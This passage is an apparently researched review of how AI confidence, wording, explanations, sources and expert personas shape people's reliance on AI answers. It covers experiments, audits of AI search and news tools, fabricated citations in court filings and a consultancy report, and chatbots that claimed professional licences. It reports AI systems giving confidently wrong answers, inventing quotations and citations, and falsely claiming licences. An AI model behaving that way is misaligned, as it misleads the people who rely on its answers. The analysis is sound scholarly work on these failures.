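*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to the context around a phrase. Participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, so they had to judge by the wording and the subject. They could rely on the hidden answer, which won or lost them points, or say they would look it up later, which scored zero. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

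Participants relied less on a moderately confident phrase such as "I believe it's" when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They seem to have compared the phrase with how the agent usually spoke. An expert persona that makes every answer more assertive could therefore change how regular users interpret its occasional hedges, although the experiment did not test personas.

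Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the agent's competence by an average of 8.1% but reliance by only 1.7%. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between participants who saw the agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. This correlation does not show that making a model seem competent would raise reliance by 30%, because people who were already inclined to rely on the agent may have given it higher ratings.

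*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an AI assistant's warmth and how closely it tailored its replies. Tone made no significant difference to participants' decisions. In every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving an expert-recommended budget to rejecting it after talking to the assistant.

According to a summary in *Rel-A.I.*, a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions found that people relied less on answers with first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", than on answers with impersonal ones, such as "it is unclear, but". If an expert persona led a model to replace first-person hedges with impersonal ones, its answers might still contain hedges but warn readers less strongly.

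### Confidence shown as a number or label

A product could also display the model's stated confidence next to each answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, using yes-or-no reasoning questions generated by a program. In an earlier part of the study, people answering alone were only slightly overconfident, estimating that they had got 70% right when they had got 66%.

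In the main test, participants answered a question and estimated the chance that they were right. One group then saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and another saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence. A control group saw neither. All participants could then revise their answers and estimates.

Seeing a model's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but it raised their confidence by more. Overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further. The changes came from participants who had been unsure at first, while accuracy and overconfidence hardly changed among those who had started out more confident.

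The models' stated confidence was too high to be a useful warning. Sun and colleagues count 80% to 90% as low, because the models rarely went lower. When a model reported confidence in that range, seeing its answer made participants more overconfident but no more accurate. They probably found the number reassuring. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, the wording followed the internal probabilities, and the least confident answers began with "I am not sure". Displaying confidence can therefore help or harm, depending on how informative it is.

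The format of an indicator also affects trust, but only slightly. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several indicators of factuality on chatbot replies. Labels describing confidence produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations. Participants trusted correct replies only 0.08 standard deviations more than incorrect ones. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

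When the researchers revealed which replies were correct, the effects of the indicators largely disappeared and correctness influenced participants' opinions most. In the experiments by Tenney and colleagues, witnesses' presentation also mattered most before people knew the truth.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An early experiment found that a wrong explanation can make people worse at judging whether a claim is true than they would be with no help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. Some participants had no help, some read ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and others read a short explanation by GPT-3.5 based on those passages.

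| Help | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations helped as much as the passages and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But where GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not notice a difference.

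Showing an argument for each side reduced this harm, but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone, because they lost some of the benefit of correct explanations when they had no verdict to follow. Each condition had only 16 people, so small differences between the kinds of help are uncertain.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2024) found similar problems when they compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow with human answers. More than half of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, citing its thoroughness and well-written style, and they overlooked its errors 39% of the time. The user study had only 12 participants, but they were programmers who knew the subject.

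A larger experiment separated the effects of explanations and sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults yes-or-no style questions with replies from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so they could answer the same question rightly or wrongly, with or without an explanation of up to 180 words, and with or without three links to sources.

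| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen misleading questions. In a pilot test, fewer than half of people answered them correctly without help. The comparison between rows is more informative, as explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased it for right answers and reduced it for wrong ones.

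On a seven-point scale, participants rated Theta's justification 5.52 on average when the explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Explanations also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65.3% without an explanation to 27.6% with one. Persuasive explanations may therefore do harm partly by discouraging readers from asking questions that could reveal the error.

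Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, and participants got 47.7% of questions right with explanations and 52.6% with sources. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, they would have got 72.1% right with explanations, 69.2% with sources and 74.2% with both. Readers lose less by accepting explanations uncritically when the model is usually right, but they are also less likely to catch its remaining errors.

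The sources worked well partly because the links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Participants clicked on at least one link in only 22% to 28% of the replies that had them. Many of those who didn't click may have judged a reply only by whether it had links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

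Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one reply put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned these at random, so something else about those three questions may have contributed.

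A later study with the same fictional model, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), found that inconsistent explanations lowered participants' confidence but did not reliably change their accuracy. As in the simulation of matched wording, doubt alone did not lead people to the right answer.

### Medical advice and the voice of a doctor

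Readers have similar difficulty with medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. Members of the public then read a mixture of doctors' answers, GPT-3 answers rated more accurate and GPT-3 answers rated less accurate, without knowing who had written each one.

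| Public's rating | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as those from doctors. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. The "low accuracy" category is broad and includes answers that most of the physicians marked as "maybe" accurate.

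People may have liked GPT-3's answers for their clarity. Participants said they understood these answers better than the doctors' forum posts, some of which were hurried and hard to follow. Length does not explain the preference, since all three kinds of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words.

In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told 100 participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label made people trust GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more, but had no significant effect on their trust in its low-accuracy answers. The researchers conclude that a label and a good answer reinforce each other. That is possible, but finding a significant effect only for the high-accuracy answers does not establish that the two effects differ.

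Text can also make an AI seem capable. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) cites an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which text describing an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed people's trust while the medical information stayed the same.

Whether a chatbot sounds like a doctor depends on the reader's experience. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read conversations with two chatbots, Verity and Max. One participant found Verity hard to take seriously because it gave patients more options than a typical Indian doctor would. Another said that Max "sounds more like a doctor" because it prescribed something with a big medicine name. Some participants saw advice to rest as failing to treat the patient.

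Wadhwa and colleagues come closest to testing how a chatbot's voice affects reliance on right and wrong advice. They showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of chatbot replies in four voices. The replies were neutral, reported what most local health workers do, told a story about a colleague, or spoke for the state health department. The advice was otherwise the same. The workers decided whether to follow right and wrong advice on questions with clear answers, such as when to give a vaccine, and on harder ones, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth.

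| Voice | Followed right advice, clear questions | Followed wrong advice, clear questions | Followed right advice, hard questions | Followed wrong advice, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| Most colleagues | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

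The workers preferred the chatbot that told stories about colleagues, which won 53 of its 61 comparisons with the others, but they also followed more of its wrong advice than any other chatbot's. The chatbot with the health department's voice won only 11 comparisons, yet the workers rejected nearly all of its wrong advice and followed most of its right advice.

In interviews, workers said that the colleague's story felt like confirmation from a friend, while the official tone made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. This explanation depends on their training, because they had learned the department's guidelines and could notice when wrong advice in its name contradicted what they remembered. Someone with no medical training has nothing to compare the advice with and might accept the official voice more readily.

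These percentages rest on few cases. The rates for wrong advice from the health department correspond to one case out of 11 and one out of 14. The paper also prints identical regression results for clear and hard questions, so it is unclear whether these are separate tests. Still, the contrast between the story and the department is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Expert personas and readers

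None of these experiments gave a model an expert persona, checked whether its answers became more accurate, and then measured how much readers relied on them. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote the replies by hand, and Shekar and colleagues changed only the label on answers that GPT-3 had already generated.

In tests by Xiao and colleagues, role prompts made answers longer but, according to the model judge, no more accurate. If readers respond to that length as they did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, an experiment on expert personas might find that they increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

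The prediction could fail for several reasons. The role prompts also lowered ratings of clarity, and the public in the medical study may have trusted GPT-3 partly because it was easy to understand. Some role prompts added caveats, which could make readers more careful. The health workers' response to the official voice shows that an authoritative voice can lead people who know the subject to check an answer.

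A direct test would have a model answer the same questions with a neutral prompt, an expert persona, and a neutral prompt that asks for answers as long as the expert's. Researchers would check every answer, show each reader one version, and record how often readers accepted right and wrong answers. Comparing the expert persona with the neutral prompt would give the persona's total effect, and comparing the persona with the length-matched prompt would show how much of that effect comes from the expert style of the answers rather than their length. Telling half the readers that the assistant is an expert would separate the effect of the label from that of the text.

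The useful measure is the one that Wadhwa and colleagues call calibrated trust:

$$P(\text{follow} \mid \text{right advice}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong advice})$$

With the health department's voice on clear questions, workers followed right advice 90.5% of the time and wrong advice 9.1% of the time, a difference of 81.4 points. With the colleague's story, they followed right advice 75.0% of the time and wrong advice 90.0% of the time, a difference of −15 points. A persona that raised both rates by ten points would make people more trusting but leave this difference unchanged.

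### Readers outside the experiments

Most participants were members of the public paid to judge answers on subjects they knew little about. Knowledge might help readers notice errors, but the evidence is limited. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% did not judge GPT-3.5's answers significantly better. However, self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, and few participants were experts on the questions.

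Experts can be biased too. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to rate answers from GPT-3 and from doctors. Six who did not know the source rated both about equally, while three who did rated GPT-3's answers lower. These were different physicians, so part of the gap may reflect personal standards.

Readers also had fewer ways to check an answer than they normally would. Steyvers and colleagues told their trivia participants not to look anything up, and participants in *Rel-A.I.* earned no points for choosing to look something up. People without other evidence have to depend more on wording and length, so these experiments may overstate how much style influences people who can check an answer elsewhere.

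Other features of the experiments could have the opposite effect. Participants knew that their task was to judge or use an AI's answers, and many saw far more wrong answers than a good product would give. Both could make them more suspicious than someone who asks a quick question at work. The low rate of clicking on sources in the study by Kim and colleagues suggests that many people don't check an answer even when they are given a link.

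Most of the answers came from models released between 2020 and 2024, even in studies published later. Newer models make fewer mistakes on common questions, so accepting their answers is more often the right choice. But readers may find the remaining mistakes harder to pick out if the easily noticed ones have disappeared.

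## Observations of AI products in use

Court records and audits of AI products show that confident errors reach people outside experiments and that some people act on them. These sources rarely show what would have happened if the same answer had sounded less sure, because no one saw a differently worded version. The model, the search tool and a hidden system prompt all shape a product's answers, so an auditor usually can't tell which of them produced an assured tone.

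### Audits of search tools and news answers

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts that brought up the article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

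*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that AI search tools got more than 60% of queries wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but it signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies and never declined to answer. At least 119 of its 134 wrong answers (89%) therefore carried no warning.

The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than the free versions, but they also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined to answer less often. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers blocked its web crawler. Its refusals therefore did not reliably indicate which articles it could have found.

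Many answers also included details that looked like evidence. Of Grok 3's 200 replies, 154 cited a web address that led to an error page. Clicking the link would have revealed the problem, but few participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues clicked on the links they saw.

The researchers ran each query only once per tool, and few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt. Some publishers also blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the tools could not have found every article. The researchers expected the tools to report that they could not find an article instead of guessing. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how the tools handle everyday questions, but the test shows how they responded when they failed to find an article.

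*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used more typical questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 news questions chosen from those audiences had asked. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities.

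| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

An answer could count toward the overall figure of 45% because a true claim had a missing or irrelevant source, so that figure is not the share of false answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with rates between 18% and 22% across the four assistants. Gemini's sourcing was much worse than that of the others, but its facts were about as reliable.

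Twelve percent of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant problems with the quotations. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity gave two statements about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, each with a numbered link to a BBC article. It had changed the wording of one. The other was not in the linked article, and the BBC could not find it anywhere else.

The journalists described the assistants' confident tone but did not measure it. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini's answer was that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A companion guide for developers from the EBU and BBC lists an over-confident tone as a separate type of error.

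The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), a count that includes extra questions on local topics. They had refused 3% in a BBC test in December 2024. Among the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, so the answers improved while refusals became rarer. However, the first round included paid versions of some products, and the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

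NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information in the news, reported the opposite trend in research that the EBU and BBC cite. In the year to August 2025, the share of its questions that chatbots did not answer fell from 31% to zero, while false information in their answers became more common. Both results can be right, because better search can improve most answers while fewer refusals expose users to more errors on the hardest questions.

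Both audits tested products from the first half of 2025. ChatGPT's default model in the EBU and BBC study was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so the percentages do not measure current error rates.

### Invented citations in court

A legal citation lists the names of the parties, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and the year in a fixed format, which makes a false citation easy to generate. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks court cases involving false citations, told AFP that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether a citation is real is to look it up (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

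Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal documents. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them issued that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to figures the software vendor Vaquill (2026) took from the database's website. Charlotin includes some cases in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, and leaves out false citations unrelated to AI.

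The true number is probably much higher. The law blog post *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) points out that many invented citations go unnoticed and that judges do not mention all the ones they notice. In addition, most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in searchable collections. The database cannot show how often AI-generated citations are wrong, because no one counts the filings in which they are right. Its growth could reflect more use of AI, closer checking by judges, or both.

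The count also does not show why people relied on the false material. A Louisiana case from May 2026 gives some evidence of what one lawyer believed. He had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. He asked Claude to correct them, then submitted the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000. According to the court's order, as The Straits Times reports, the lawyer had believed that the output was accurate.

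The sequence of events is informative, even though people facing punishment have a reason to describe their mistakes as honest ones. After learning of several errors, this lawyer still trusted the same source to fix them, whereas mock jurors in the experiments by Tenney and colleagues trusted a confident witness less after learning of an error.

In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York lawyer cited 60 decisions in his brief, 14 of which did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and a later filing contained one more. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59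 in fees and costs.

The 46 real decisions would have made the false ones harder to find by spot checks. Someone who looked up three of the 60 citations at random would have had a 44% chance of finding that all three existed. Checking that a decision existed would also not have caught every error, because the brief attributed quotations to some real decisions that did not contain them.

### An invented citation in a judge's order

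Judges' staff have made the same mistake. On 20 July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. According to a letter to the judge from Senator Grassley (2025), the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

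Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order and that his office had published an early draft without its usual review. The false details may therefore have reached the public because no one checked the draft, rather than because someone read them and found them convincing.

The replacement order is better evidence that a person checking a text can miss realistic but false details. The state's lawyers had pointed out errors in the first version, and the judge issued a corrected one three days later. It still cited a 1974 federal appeals court decision, "Cousins v. School Bd. of City of Norfolk", with a volume and page numbers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025), quoting a report by Mississippi Today, notes that this case does not appear to exist. Whoever corrected the order had a specific reason to distrust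 its contents but still left in a citation that a short search would have exposed.

Wingate maintained that the mistakes came from a failure to check information and did not affect the core legal reasoning. On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court rejected that defence. It removed him from the case and cancelled a later order he had made, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In passages quoted by National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the court objected that he had deleted the false material without explaining why the order should stand without it. The court also found serious errors of law, so its decision rested only partly on the invented details.

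Wingate's office now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final version, so the check does not depend on anyone noticing that a citation looks wrong. A specialised tool alone would be a weaker safeguard. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that AI legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

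### Invented references in a consultancy report

In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the roughly A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that the writers had used a GPT-4o system. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

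Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, uncovered the errors after he noticed a book attributed to a colleague. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The professor's name and the book title would have made the report look well researched to most readers, but they made the error easy to find for someone who knew her work.

In that report and in the court filings, people put AI-generated text into documents under their own names, so the final readers were relying partly on the reputation of a consultancy, a lawyer or a judge. These cases show how several people can pass on invented detail, but they don't show how much the detail itself influenced readers and how much readers trusted the person who signed the document.

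### Chatbots that claim a professional licence

Some products present chatbots to users as experts. On platforms such as Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, people can create chatbots with a name and a role, including "therapist". In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state officials to investigate such chatbots, alleging that the chatbots falsely claimed to be licensed and promised confidentiality. In August, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Neither the complaint nor the opening of an investigation establishes that the companies broke the law or shows how many users believed the chatbots' claims.

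A false licence differs from an assured tone because a licence normally means that someone else has tested the adviser, and users can't easily tell for themselves whether medical advice is sound. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, the label "doctor" increased people's trust in some AI answers even though the text was the same.

California's governor approved a law on such claims, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), on 11 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Earlier rules barred unlicensed people and companies from presenting themselves as health professionals but did not explicitly cover AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025).

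The law makes existing restrictions on professional titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the system's advice, care, reports or assessments. Each use counts as a separate violation, so a chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor could create a new violation in every conversation. The board that licenses the profession can ask a court to order the company to stop.

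The law does not prohibit AI systems from giving health advice or set a standard of accuracy for that advice. A chatbot can give a long, technical and wrong answer about chest pain without breaking this law if the product does not use a protected title or imply that a licensed person is responsible for the answer.

The law clearly prohibits a chatbot from telling a patient "I'm a licensed physician", but its application to persona prompts is less clear. A developer might put "You are an experienced physician" in a hidden system prompt and tell users that they are talking to an AI. The text does not specify whether an instruction that users never see counts as using the term in the system's "functionality". The law covers those who develop or deploy a system, so it does not seem aimed at someone who types "act as a doctor" into a general chatbot for their own use.

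### Developers' advice on expert roles

AI developers have recommended expert personas, and Basil and colleagues list examples from three companies. Google's guide to its Vertex AI platform advised users to "assign a role", Anthropic's documentation included the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's developer materials suggested "You are a world-class Python developer". This advice relies on a form of the elicitation argument, but Basil and colleagues found little sign in their own test that expert personas helped.

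An earlier Anthropic guide recommended assigning Claude a role for greater accuracy in complex work, such as legal analysis, and for a suitable tone and better focus. Anthropic's guidance from early 2026 still recommended a role, but described its purpose as focusing Claude's behaviour and tone. OpenAI's 2025 guide suggested that developers begin their instructions with the assistant's identity, meaning its purpose, communication style and overall goals. Such advice can be sound even if a role adds no knowledge, because a developer may need a tutor to sound different from a customer service agent.

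Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary for business readers, makes a similar distinction. It recommends using clear instructions, relevant context and examples to improve answers, and personas to change tone and framing. A model given the role of a compliance officer would mention different risks and opportunities than one given the role of a sales executive. A role can therefore change which true facts an answer includes. This matters to someone making a decision, even if both answers would score the same for accuracy.

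### Developers' aims for expressing uncertainty

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, tells models to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond their knowledge. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

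This ranking places confident errors below hedged ones, unlike right-or-wrong grading, but it does not determine when a model should hedge. That depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating it confidently averages 0.4 points and hedging averages 0.2, so the model should sound confident. If a confident wrong answer is worth −4 points instead, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the confident version averages −0.4 points and hedging becomes the best choice.

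Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It allows businesses to give Claude a different name and personality, but says Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Under these rules, a business could give Claude a doctor's manner but could not have it claim to be a human doctor when a patient sincerely asks.

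These documents state aims, so product behaviour has to be measured separately. When the Tow Center tested ChatGPT in February 2025, the Model Spec had for nine months ranked confident errors as the worst outcome and declining to answer as better than any wrong answer. ChatGPT still gave at least 119 wrong answers without a warning and never declined to answer. The test covered only one unusual task, so it does not show how far ChatGPT generally departed from OpenAI's aims.

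The evidence on Claude is mixed. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer most questions in SimpleQA Verified, which fits the aim of admitting what it doesn't know, but Claude Opus 4.5 made many unsupported claims on *HalluHard*. Anthropic released both models before it published the constitution, so neither result measures the document's effect.

A test of either company's aims would need to record separately how often a product hedges its wrong answers and its right ones. The Tow Center counted how often ChatGPT expressed doubt but did not report how often it did so in wrong answers.
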